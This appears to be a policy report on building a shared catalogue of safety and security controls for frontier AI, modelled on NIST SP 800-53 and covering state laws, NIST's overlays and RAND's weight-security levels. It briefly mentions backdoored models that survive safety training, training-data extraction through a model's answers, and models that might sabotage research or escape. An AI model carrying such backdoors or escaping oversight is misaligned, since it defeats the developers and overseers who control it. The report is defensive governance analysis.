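# A shared catalogue of safety and security controls for frontier AI, and who should build it

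## What is a catalogue of controls?

A control catalogue is an organised, numbered list of measures that reduce risk. An organisation selects the measures it needs, and somebody else can then check whether it has put them in place. The best-known example is Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53), a catalogue of cybersecurity and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a US government agency that publishes standards and guidance but has no power to regulate.

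*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar catalogue for the most capable AI models, to be written by NIST or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) or the Partnership on AI (PAI). The FMF is a non-profit, founded in July 2023, through which the leading AI developers publish shared safety and security practices. PAI is a non-profit whose members include companies, civil society groups and academic institutions.

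### Models and controls

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one in August 2025, and newer models have since overtaken it. Ee and colleagues used a stricter definition from the FMF, which requires a frontier model to exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The looser definition suits a catalogue better because, read literally, the stricter one would stop covering a model once a rival overtook it, even though thieves would still want to steal it and people could still misuse it.

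In auditing, a control is a specific technical or organisational measure that an organisation takes to reduce a risk and that someone can check. This report uses the word in that sense, not in the AI researcher's sense of keeping a machine in check. For example, a rule that two managers must sign every payment above $10,000 is a control because an auditor can look for the signatures in the payment records, whereas a resolution to be careful with money is too vague to check.

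Controls for AI can usefully be divided into security controls and safety controls. A security control protects the model, its data and the systems it runs on from theft, tampering or misuse by intruders or insiders. One example is encrypting the file that holds a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A safety control reduces harm done by the model itself or by people using it. One example is a filter that blocks requests for help in making a pathogen.

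SP 800-53 covers security and privacy, but its definitions exclude most of AI safety. NIST (2020) defines security controls as safeguards for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. A model that explains to a paying customer how to culture a dangerous virus may do so without leaking secrets, corrupting data or causing an outage. Some measures serve both security and safety. For example, a log of what an AI agent did on a company's network helps to catch both intruders and misbehaving agents. But a catalogue for frontier AI would also need entries with no counterpart in SP 800-53.

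### SP 800-53, followed through one control

NIST sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, IR for incident response, PS for personnel security, and SR for supply chain risk management. The catalogue holds more than 1,000 controls, including optional additions. Controls are numbered in the order they entered the catalogue, not by importance. NIST never reuses the number of a withdrawn control, so a number cited in an old audit report still refers to the same control.

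AC-6, the sixth control in the access control family, is titled "Least Privilege". Its one-sentence text requires an organisation to give users, and the programs that act for them, only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". NCSC New Zealand's *Critical Controls* explains that a user with few rights is less likely to do something sensitive by mistake, and that an attacker who takes over that user's account gets less access.

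NIST accompanies the control text with a discussion, which gives advice and examples, and a list of related controls. AC-6 has twelve related controls, including AC-5, separation of duties, under which the people who administer access should not also administer the audit logs. AC-6 also has ten enhancements, which add something to the base control or make it stronger. An organisation cannot choose an enhancement without also adopting the base control. The enhancements start to make the control enforceable. The base sentence alone would be hard to hold anyone to, because almost any company could argue that its staff need the access they have.

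Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. Enhancement 7 of AC-6 requires the organisation to review the privileges of certain roles at a certain frequency and remove any that people no longer need, but leaves the roles and frequency blank. An AI developer could write "everyone who can read the model weights" and "every 30 days", or "the help desk" and "every three years". Either version would be complete and carry the label AC-6(7). NIST cautions that two controls with the same identifier need not be the same, and that one has to check what went into the blanks. Other controls have a list of options instead of an open blank. Under AC-7, on failed log-ons, an organisation can choose to lock the account, delay the next attempt, alert an administrator or take some other action. Once the organisation has filled a blank, the value becomes part of the control, and an assessor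 judges the organisation against the completed sentence.

Even when a control has no blanks, an organization has to turn its principle into specific rules. For example, Texas A&M University's *AC-6 Least Privilege* has staff create accounts with only the privileges that routine tasks require, and raise privileges only as needed.

No organisation adopts the whole catalogue. To give people a starting point, NIST publishes a companion volume, SP 800-53B, with three security baselines, which are sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. The organisation first rates how much harm would follow if a system lost its confidentiality, its integrity or its availability. The highest of the three ratings then decides the baseline. A public page of flood warnings holds no secrets, but if false readings could do moderate harm, the page needs at least the moderate baseline. AC-6 is absent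 from the low baseline. It appears in the other two, with the enhancements that NIST assigns to each:

| Enhancement to AC-6, in plain words | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the people who may reach security functions and settings | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Have those people use an ordinary account for other work | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Allow administrator commands over a network only for compelling needs, and record why | No | Yes |
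| 4. Separate processing domains, such as virtual machines, to allow finer division of rights | No | No |
| 5. Restrict administrator accounts to chosen staff or roles | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Bar outsiders from administrator access | No | No |
| 7. Review privileges regularly and remove those nobody needs | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Stop chosen software from running with more rights than its user has | No | No |
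| 9. Log the use of privileged functions | Yes | Yes |
| 10. Prevent ordinary users from executing privileged functions | Yes | Yes |

An organisation may change a baseline, which NIST calls tailoring. It can add controls, remove some or replace them with others that do the same job, but it has to record its reasons and may not drop a control arbitrarily. Tailoring matters a good deal for frontier AI because NIST did not assume, in any of the baselines, that an organisation has malicious insiders or faces advanced persistent threats. These threats are skilled, well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. An organisation with either problem probably needs further controls, so a developer that worries about a foreign intelligence service or a bribed employee should treat even the high baseline as a starting point.

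An overlay is a set of changes and additions that fits the general catalogue to one technology or use, so that organisations with the same unusual needs don't each have to tailor it themselves. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, showed how NIST staff begin. They took a risk specific to AI, the deliberate corruption of a model so that it behaves wrongly or hides a backdoor, and listed the existing controls that could reduce it, with AC-6 at the top.

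A draft outline by NIST (2026) adapts AC-6 to AI systems. It is part of the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), which NIST renamed COSIS in October 2026, and covers modest systems, such as a model that predicts when machinery will fail or one that screens job applicants. The draft keeps the one-sentence control unchanged but rewrites the discussion so that least privilege applies to models, data pipelines and AI agents as well as to people. It advises organisations to consider giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity, and limiting service accounts (the accounts that programs use) to particular datasets, model files and computers. The draft also proposes how to fill in a blank in the control on vulnerability scanning: scan when the system goes live, after any significant change to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the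 risk.

Finally, an assessor checks the controls. NIST (2022) sets out procedures for this in another companion volume, SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*. NIST says the purpose is to verify that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired results. Assessors can use three methods (examine, interview and test) and apply them to documents, mechanisms, activities and people.

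Suppose the AI developer above has adopted AC-6 with the enhancements of the moderate baseline, and has promised a review every 30 days. An assessor could examine the access policy, the current list of people who can read the weights, and the dated records of the last several reviews. If the records show a gap of four months, the developer has failed to meet the 30-day requirement it set for itself, regardless of what is written in its policy. The assessor could interview an administrator about who approves new access and what happens when a researcher changes teams. The assessor could also test the controls by logging on with an ordinary account, trying to switch off the monitoring, and then checking the logs for a trace of privileged commands. The assessor then writes a report, and NIST expects the developer to correct the deficiencies and draw up a plan with milestones.

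Assessors have traditionally marked each control as satisfied or not. NIST sees a weakness in this approach because one control may fail while the overall protection stays intact, so it suggests also judging groups of controls that serve a common purpose. For example, thirty missed days of review matter less if only four people could ever access the model weights.

### Frameworks, policies, standards and laws

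People often use the word "framework" for a catalogue, and the two do overlap. A risk framework organises the work of managing risk at a high level. The relevant one here is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary document from January 2023 with four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and the culture of the organisation.
- **Map** covers the context in which an AI system will operate and the risks that arise there.
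- **Measure** covers testing, analysing and tracking those risks.
- **Manage** covers deciding which risks come first and acting on them.

Each function divides into categories and subcategories, and each subcategory describes an outcome. Under Measure 2.7, for example, an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system, but chooses how to do so.

Outcomes and controls are less distinct than this suggests. NIST made the controls in the current revision of SP 800-53 "outcome-based", and the base text of AC-6 is hardly more specific than Measure 2.7. The catalogue differs in what is attached to that text: enhancements, blanks that the organisation must fill in with a number or a name, and a procedure that an outsider can use to determine whether the organisation has fallen short.

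A company's own safety policy can be just as specific, but the company writes it for itself and can rewrite it. Two developers' policies are hard to compare because they may use different terms and thresholds. A certifiable standard comes from a standards body and sets requirements that an independent auditor can certify an organization against. The usual example is ISO/IEC 27001, for managing information security. Its content overlaps with that of SP 800-53. The Art of Service's *FedRAMP High*, a commercial comparison of security rules, matches AC-6 to four ISO/IEC 27001 items, including one on privileged access rights. However, NIST issues no certificates for SP 800-53. A law differs from all of these because the state can punish those who break it.

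Take one risk, that an employee copies the weights of a frontier model and sells them. All five could address it:

| Document | How it could treat the theft | If the developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | The developer evaluates how well it protects the model and documents the result | Nothing happens; use is voluntary |
| Control catalogue | The developer reviews every 30 days who can read the weights and removes needless access | Nothing happens, unless a contract, policy or law requires the control |
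| Company policy | The developer promises that, above a stated level of capability, at most 20 named employees will have access | Critics complain, and the company may change the policy |
| Certifiable standard | The developer runs a documented process for granting privileged access, and an outside auditor inspects it | The developer gets no certificate, or loses the one it has |
| Law | The developer must protect the weights adequately against theft | A regulator or court imposes a penalty |

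These documents work best in combination, and SP 800-53 owes much of its influence to other documents that require its use. AC-6 has no legal force of its own. But a US statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, requires minimum controls for federal information systems, including those that contractors run. Together with a White House budget office circular, the statute makes SP 800-53 mandatory for those systems. Everyone else is "encouraged to consider" the catalogue, in NIST's words. The statute could stay short because the details were in SP 800-53, which engineers could revise without going back to Congress.

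## Who proposed one for frontier AI, and why?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a non-profit that studies how to manage the risks of frontier AI, published the proposal on 13 October 2023. Ee and colleagues made seven recommendations in it. The first was that NIST or the FMF should decide which parts of the AI RMF matter most for frontier developers. The second was the catalogue, which would supply specific ways to achieve the outcomes prioritised under the first.

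The passage on the catalogue is only four paragraphs long and drafts no entries. It gives three benefits. A comprehensive catalogue would make it easier to:

- find measures that a developer could take
- judge whether the measures already in place are complete
- compare one developer's approach with another's.

Ee and colleagues modelled their proposed catalogue on SP 800-53 and gave AC-6, its control on least privilege, as a sample entry. In 2023, they knew of nothing similarly comprehensive for frontier AI.

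They wanted NIST to lead the work, "ideally". Failing that, they thought an industry body could potentially do it, such as the FMF, PAI or another forum of the kind AI companies had just promised the White House they would establish or join. They don't explain in this passage why they put NIST first, but elsewhere they praise how it wrote the AI RMF, over 18 months and with extensive comments from government, industry and civil society. They also don't say in the passage who would pay for the catalogue, update it or make anyone use it.

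In the meantime, they advised organisations to collect existing guidance for each aspect of the problem. Developers could use SP 800-53 for the cybersecurity of their systems. They could use draft guidance from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley, which adapts the AI RMF to general-purpose models, for catastrophic risks. This approach is workable, but every developer ends up with a different collection.

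### Several independent layers

The argument for a catalogue starts from defence in depth, the principle of having several layers of protection so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". Ee and colleagues illustrate it with an accident in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them began its detonation sequence. It had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, and the last, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

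At Goldsboro, one event disabled three of the four layers, so the accident is as much a lesson about the independence of layers as about their number, which usually gets the attention. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, a tsunami also knocked out the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries together. Suppose that three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If a shared weakness disables all three one time in twenty, total failure is at least fifty times as likely, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness barely helps.

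Nuclear engineers want layers of protection to differ in design, for example by using equipment from different manufacturers, and they keep backups. Ee and colleagues borrowed these principles but not the engineering. Reactors come in a few well-understood designs, and operators can make them safe by shutting them down. AI systems vary far more, change quickly and face people who are trying to break them. The computer networks that cybersecurity staff defend are similar in all three ways, so Ee and colleagues modelled their proposal on cybersecurity.

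A developer using this method first adopts the AI RMF, or something equivalent, to get a full list of the categories of defence. It then marks some categories as high priority, using guidance such as CLTC's, and puts several independent measures in place for each of those. For example, to work out how people might misuse a new model, one team could write scenarios, another could work through a published taxonomy of risks, and a third could challenge the conclusions of both. If a developer cannot find enough measures for the level of risk, Ee and colleagues say that it may need to invent some and delay the model's release.

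A catalogue would help with the last step by giving developers somewhere to look for a third or fourth layer. An ordinary list would not be enough, because two filters could be separate entries but rely on the same underlying model and fail on the same input. To support defence in depth, each entry would have to state what the control depends on, so that a developer could avoid choosing four controls with the same weakness. SP 800-53 lists related controls for each entry, but related controls do not necessarily fail together.

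### Three ways to sort the controls

Ee and colleagues describe three ways to organise safety and security measures, all taken from cybersecurity. They consider the three complementary because each overlooks something.

| Sorted by | What goes together | Strength | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Measures with the same purpose, such as governance or testing | Includes general protections, such as insider security, that help even against unforeseen risks | Hard to set priorities or to check cover against a particular threat |
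| Stage of development | Measures for the same phase, from planning to operation | Encourages developers to fix problems early and to keep watching after release | Can miss measures that span several stages, and what outsiders do with the model |
| Threat | Measures against the same attacker technique | Tests the defences from the attacker's side | Little use where no attacker is involved, as with mass unemployment |

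Sorted by function, the controls against theft of model weights sit under headings such as access control and insider security, where a security manager would expect them. Sorted by stage, they are spread across the model's life, because the developer has to limit access during training, decide at release whether to publish the weights, and guard them for as long as the model is in use. Sorting by threat brings up some attackers that the other two methods could easily miss. These attackers can replicate a model without removing any files from the developer's network, so securing the weights does not stop them.

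The best-known threat-based resource is ATT&CK, a database of hacker behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. In 2023 it held more than 300 techniques under 14 headings. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of security professionals at 325 companies in which 81% reported using it. Only 57% found it helpful for spotting gaps in their security tools, and 43% had trouble matching events on their networks to its techniques. Evidently, a list of attacks also needs to be linked to defences, which MITRE's own foundation had partly done by mapping ATT&CK techniques to the controls in SP 800-53.

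That mapping suggests that a catalogue for frontier AI could use all three, with controls numbered by function and indexed by stage and by threat. Ee and colleagues advised starting with function, mainly because the AI RMF already existed. They wanted the threat index to have two parts, one on attacks against models and another on attacks that use models, such as large-scale phishing campaigns. They also thought the owners should consider restricting access to the threat index.

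### A trial on the commitments of July 2023

To show what such frameworks are good for, Ee and colleagues tried two of them on a real document. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made voluntary commitments to the White House. The main ones were to:

1. test models for security before release, internally and externally
2. share information on safety practices and on attempts to get round safeguards
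3. protect model weights from hackers and insiders
4. let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks
6. report publicly on what models can and cannot do
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.

Ee and colleagues matched each commitment to the relevant parts of the AI RMF. The companies had promised a good deal under Map and Measure but little under Manage, the function for acting on the risks found. In particular, no commitment made a model's release depend on its test results, so a company could have found a dangerous capability and released the model anyway without breaking any commitment. The commitments also did not cover monitoring and incident response after release, or the internal responsibilities and staff powers that make up a culture of risk management.

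Sorting the commitments by stage of development gave a similar result. Most applied late, around testing and release, and few addressed the choice of training data or safer ways to design a model. Ee and colleagues did not try the threat-based approach because the resources for it were too limited.

The exercise was useful, and the gap between testing and release decisions is serious, but two limits bear on the case for a catalogue. First, the exercise was coarse. Ee and colleagues counted a category as covered if a commitment touched any part of it, and did not ask whether there were several independent layers because the commitments were too brief. Second, they could find no place in the AI RMF for the commitment to protect model weights, and had to refer to NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework. A company that relied on the AI RMF alone could have left out one of the most important protections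 without noticing.

### What each benefit requires

How far do the three benefits follow from having a catalogue? Each depends on things that a list does not automatically provide.

**Finding measures** is the easiest, because the catalogue only has to contain useful measures that its reader did not already know. Newer developers and government officials would probably gain most, since the leading companies invented many of the measures themselves. Those companies would have to disclose what they do in enough detail for others to copy. Plenty of possible measures had been identified even in 2023. Ee and colleagues mention a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research non-profit, that had asked experts to rate 50 possible measures for AI companies.

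**Judging completeness** is harder because the catalogue must itself be complete. Otherwise it may have no place for an important area, as happened with weight security. Even a very long list is weak evidence of completeness unless somebody has started from the risks and checked that each has controls against it. Readers also need to know which controls a given developer ought to have, so a catalogue for frontier AI would need its own baselines.

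**Comparing developers** fairly requires the most: the same controls, the values each company put in the blanks, and some assurance that the company does what it reports. A catalogue can standardise the controls, but it takes contracts, laws or public pressure to make companies publish the values and let others check them.

Outside groups already compare developers, each using its own criteria. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, describes several of these comparisons. One, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Another graded companies on the safety commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Shared controls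 would make it clearer whether two graders disagreed about the facts or about what counts as good, though arguments over grades would continue.

### Is it too early?

The most serious objection is that the science is too new for anyone to standardise safety measures. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from people who favour common standards. Ee and colleagues point out that the state of the art in 2016 was AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go, and that the design behind today's language models appeared only in 2017. They also grouped training and alignment (getting a model to behave as intended) into one broad stage of development because companies' alignment methods were still changing.

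On this view, a premature catalogue is worse than none, because it gives unproven measures an official standing and draws money away from the search for better ones. Auditors have good reason to think that a second signature makes fraud harder, but many AI safety measures have no comparable record, and some that look sound have failed in tests. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train models out of bad behaviour. Some models that had learned from deliberately corrupted data went on misbehaving after this training. If NIST had made the training a numbered control in 2023, developers would have paid for it, assessors would have marked it as done, and a company with a corrupted model could have pointed to a clean report.

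According to CSIS, European lawmakers worded the EU AI Act's duties for frontier developers broadly because the technology was so new, and left the details to a code of practice.

One reply is to standardise outcomes and leave the methods open. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues recommended this for tests of dangerous capabilities, since rigid methods may quickly become obsolete. NIST would specify what a test must establish, such as whether a model can help someone to obtain a biological weapon, and evaluators would choose the method. This helps keep the standard from going out of date, but a developer could choose a weak test, get a reassuring result and report that it had achieved the outcome.

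GovAI researchers replied differently in the same round of comments. In *Response to the RFI related to NIST’s assignments under the Executive Order*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) accepted that safety practices were "still emerging" but argued that developers could already take concrete actions, from risk assessment to information security. They asked NIST to recommend a range of specific practices for the most capable models, drawing on nine that the British government had published in 2023.

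They also proposed combining rules with estimates of risk, in case the rules turn out to be wrong. Operators of nuclear plants have to follow a long list of regulations and, separately, keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below 1 in 100,000 a year. A developer could likewise follow a set of controls and also refuse to release any model that raised the chance of a biological attack on US soil by more than, say, 0.1%. If the estimate was too high even with all the controls in place, the developer would know that the controls were not enough. The estimate is the weak point, because the methods for producing one are still under development, as Schuett and colleagues concede, and a chance of 0.1% is very hard to measure for such a rare event.

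The objection is strong for training methods and tests for deception, which depend on unsettled science. It is much weaker for restricting who can copy the weights, which is ordinary security work, and for requiring a named executive to read the test results before a release, which does not depend on any theory of how neural networks learn. A catalogue could account for this difference by stating the evidence for each control and keeping the experimental ones out of any baseline.

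Waiting also has drawbacks. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had written safety policies with different methods and definitions. As a result, the policies were hard to compare, and a small pool of specialists was doing the same work twice. The potential harms have also grown. In 2023 Ee and colleagues thought models like GPT-4 were unlikely to have severe effects on the economy or national security. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that CSIS said could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House briefly considered a government review of such models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme.

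The two groups that wrote to NIST in 2024 asked for common guidance on particular practices. A catalogue would be one way to provide it, but neither group asked for a numbered catalogue on the scale of SP 800-53.

### State laws that refer to standards

Since 2023, legislation has done the most to strengthen the case for a shared catalogue. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company approaches ten topics. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus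 best practices".

This requires developers to describe an approach, but not to adopt any standard. The Act does not define the three terms, name any document or make anyone responsible for keeping a list. One developer could therefore list forty controls from SP 800-53 with the values it had chosen for each, while another could write that it follows developments in standards and adopts them where appropriate. Both could argue that they had complied.

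The penalties may even encourage developers to give the vaguer answer. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, so a company cannot safely claim to follow a standard it ignores, but it can avoid that risk by claiming little.

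An agreed catalogue would make it easier to recognise a framework with little substance, though it would not change the legal duty. The state's Attorney General, who alone can sue for these penalties, could see which well-known controls a framework left out, and so could a journalist or an insurer. At present, each would first have to establish the industry's best practices, which the developers know better than anyone else. The legislature found that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent enough and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The Act made reporting mandatory and standardised its topics, but left each company to decide how specific to be. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

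New York followed California when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking California's law. It includes the same clause on standards, except that the text from the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. That should rule out the emptiest answers, but New York's officials will have to decide how much detail is enough. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that developers must also review their frameworks every year and publish a justification for any material change. An agreed list of controls would help readers of those justifications judge whether a change strengthens or weakens a framework.

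Illinois has gone further and approved a bill, SB 315, that requires third-party evaluation. CSIS compared the state bills, the EU's rules and voluntary schemes, and found agreement on four duties: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. Governments increasingly agree on such broad duties but largely leave developers to choose the specific measures for meeting them, which a catalogue would set out.

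SB 53 could also give such a document legal force, though only for reporting serious incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. It complies with California's reporting rules if it meets the federal standards and violates California law if it doesn't. A NIST catalogue could qualify if its control on incident reporting were strict enough.

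## How much of the catalogue already exists?

As of December 2026, three years after Ee and colleagues' proposal, no comprehensive catalogue for frontier AI covers both security and safety. Much of the security half exists, but mostly as drafts or in versions meant for ordinary business users of AI. The safety half is further behind. Developers have described many of their safety measures, but in prose that an assessor could not easily check. The US government has published one short list of numbered practices, on AI agents that act without instruction.

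### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST's COSIS project is the closest thing to an official start. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* traces it to requests from participants at a workshop on AI and cybersecurity. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and proposed overlays for five uses of SP 800-53:

1. adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model
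2. using and fine-tuning predictive AI
3. using a single AI agent
4. using several agents that work together
5. security controls for AI developers.

The first four are for organisations that use AI. Only the fifth is for the companies that build it, and all five are voluntary.

The work has run late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, for discussion at a workshop. At that point, NIST (2026) planned to publish the first full drafts between April and June and to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". The volume for AI developers was to come after a general introduction and the volumes on predictive and generative AI.

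At the start of December 2026, the January outline was still the newest document on NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, and no full draft overlay had appeared. The main change since January was the project's new name, COSIS, adopted on 20 October after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

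The outline works through 11 controls and enhancements and names another 48 that NIST might include. NIST rewrites the discussion for all 11 but doesn't change what any of them requires. It also fills in a blank in one, on vulnerability scanning.

One of the 11, SC-7(10), shows what an overlay can add. For this enhancement, SP 800-53 requires the organisation to prevent exfiltration (getting data out of a system without permission) and to test for it at a frequency it chooses. The moderate baseline leaves the enhancement out, so the overlay first adds it to the list. NIST then says when it applies (once the model is in use, and during maintenance) and which known attacks on AI it counters.

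The new discussion explains that an attacker may be able to extract a model's training data through its answers, rather than by copying a file, and will get more if they have first planted data in the model. NIST therefore suggests that tests also look for planted data. It still leaves the testing frequency blank, advising that it may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

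The same entry shows how poorly the outline fits frontier AI. NIST assumes that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training than after deployment. That is reasonable for a model that sorts job applications, but probably backwards for a frontier developer, whose most valuable weights may belong to a model that it is still training or has not released. NIST also assumes that the organisation has a moderate-impact system and has already adopted the moderate baseline, though it has said it will revisit this assumption.

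A bigger limit is that the overlays, like SP 800-53 itself, focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability. They therefore leave out most misuse by customers, most harm an agent could do with access it was supposed to have, and the decision whether to release a model.

The overlay for developers could narrow the gap a little. *COSAiS Use Cases* outlines NIST's plan to map SP 800-53 to SP 800-218A, on secure software development for generative AI, and AI 800-1, a draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. But a mapping can only connect a misuse practice to a security control that already exists, and SP 800-53 has no control for training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents. NIST did ask for comments on whether the overlays should add controls that SP 800-53 lacks, so safety controls could in principle be added that way.

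NIST is also working at the more general level of outcomes. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It supplements the overlays and does not replace them.

### Model weights have the most detailed controls

Outside NIST, the most detailed work is on stopping the theft of model weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* what a developer would need to do against increasingly capable thieves. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

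- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professionals who attack whatever looks easy
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- **SL4:** routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies and similar institutions
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

For each level, RAND wrote a benchmark, a table of the security measures that a developer at that level should have. The benchmarks serve the same purpose as the baselines in SP 800-53B, but NIST bases its baselines on how much harm would follow if a system failed, while RAND bases its benchmarks on who is likely to attack it. RAND's approach is more useful for model weights, because the harm from a stolen frontier model could be very large whoever steals it, while stopping a foreign intelligence service costs far more than stopping an amateur.

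The evidence behind the benchmarks is mostly expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior or security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It also compiled a list of ways to steal weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the RAND report, counts 38 of them in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND normally listed a method if it found a real attack that had used it, or if several experts said that such attacks had happened in secret. It included a few newer methods because most of the experts who commented thought them likely. The experts sometimes disagreed sharply, and RAND warns that they did not all support every recommendation.

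RAND dealt only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It excluded tampering with a model, misuse by people with legitimate access, and plans for limiting the harm after a theft. But it covered more than the public product. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* lists five settings where RAND wanted weights protected, including research and deployment inside the company.

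In 2024 RAND considered the top level, which requires protecting a model from the most capable attackers, "currently not feasible" for models connected to the internet, and said the necessary measures could take five years to put in place (quoted in SecurityWeek). RAND's lead author has since proposed a national programme to reach that level sooner (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, began work on a standard in March 2025.

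The first draft of that standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is an overlay on SP 800-53 for frontier AI companies. It is ahead of COSIS in one respect, since COSIS does not yet have a published overlay for frontier developers. But the draft is incomplete. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special hardware, and draws on 10 of the 20 families in SP 800-53. The SL5 Task Force's web edition, updated in June 2026, lists 43 controls.

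Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They would have the developer keep its research network physically separate from the internet, and keep the weights in an even more restricted zone inside that network. The connection out of this inner zone is deliberately too slow for anyone to send the weights through it. The slow connection is a good example of an independent layer of defence, because it works even if an intruder has got past every password and monitor. However, a developer that wants to train one model across several sites may have to carry data between them on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible.

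Some of the entries fill in blanks that SP 800-53 leaves to the organisation. AC-4 requires an organisation to enforce its own policy on where information may flow. Thiergart and colleagues supply a policy that holds all data from outside in a separate staging area until it passes screening for attacks on AI. AC-3(2) requires two people to approve certain actions. Thiergart and colleagues leave developers to list these actions, with an emphasis on any involving the weights, but specify that one of the two people must hold the highest of five levels of clearance.

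An auditor could check both rules, but it is less clear whether the first one works. Thiergart and colleagues say the best available screening is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and they require developers to invest in research on better methods. A developer could therefore pass the audit with a filter that a good attacker can evade.

The draft has no family of controls for incident response, and no measures specific to a model that tries to sabotage research or escape. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider, expect many defences against insiders to help, and leave the specific measures to later versions. They consulted widely and thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but these acknowledgements do not commit anyone to the standard.

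RAND has extended its method to a developer's technical secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques that make models better, and again proposes five security levels. These secrets are harder to guard than weights because an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. RAND calls the framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so a developer can use it to work out what a given level would take, but not which level to choose.

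This work has not satisfied specialists. *AI Integrity* (June 2026), a paper on hidden backdoors and secretly disloyal models, still asked NIST to write voluntary security standards, based on RAND's levels, for frontier developers.

### The largest finished catalogue is for businesses

The document that most resembles SP 800-53 is the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards for cloud computing. Its first version had 243 control objectives in 18 domains. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes an update that brings the total to 247.

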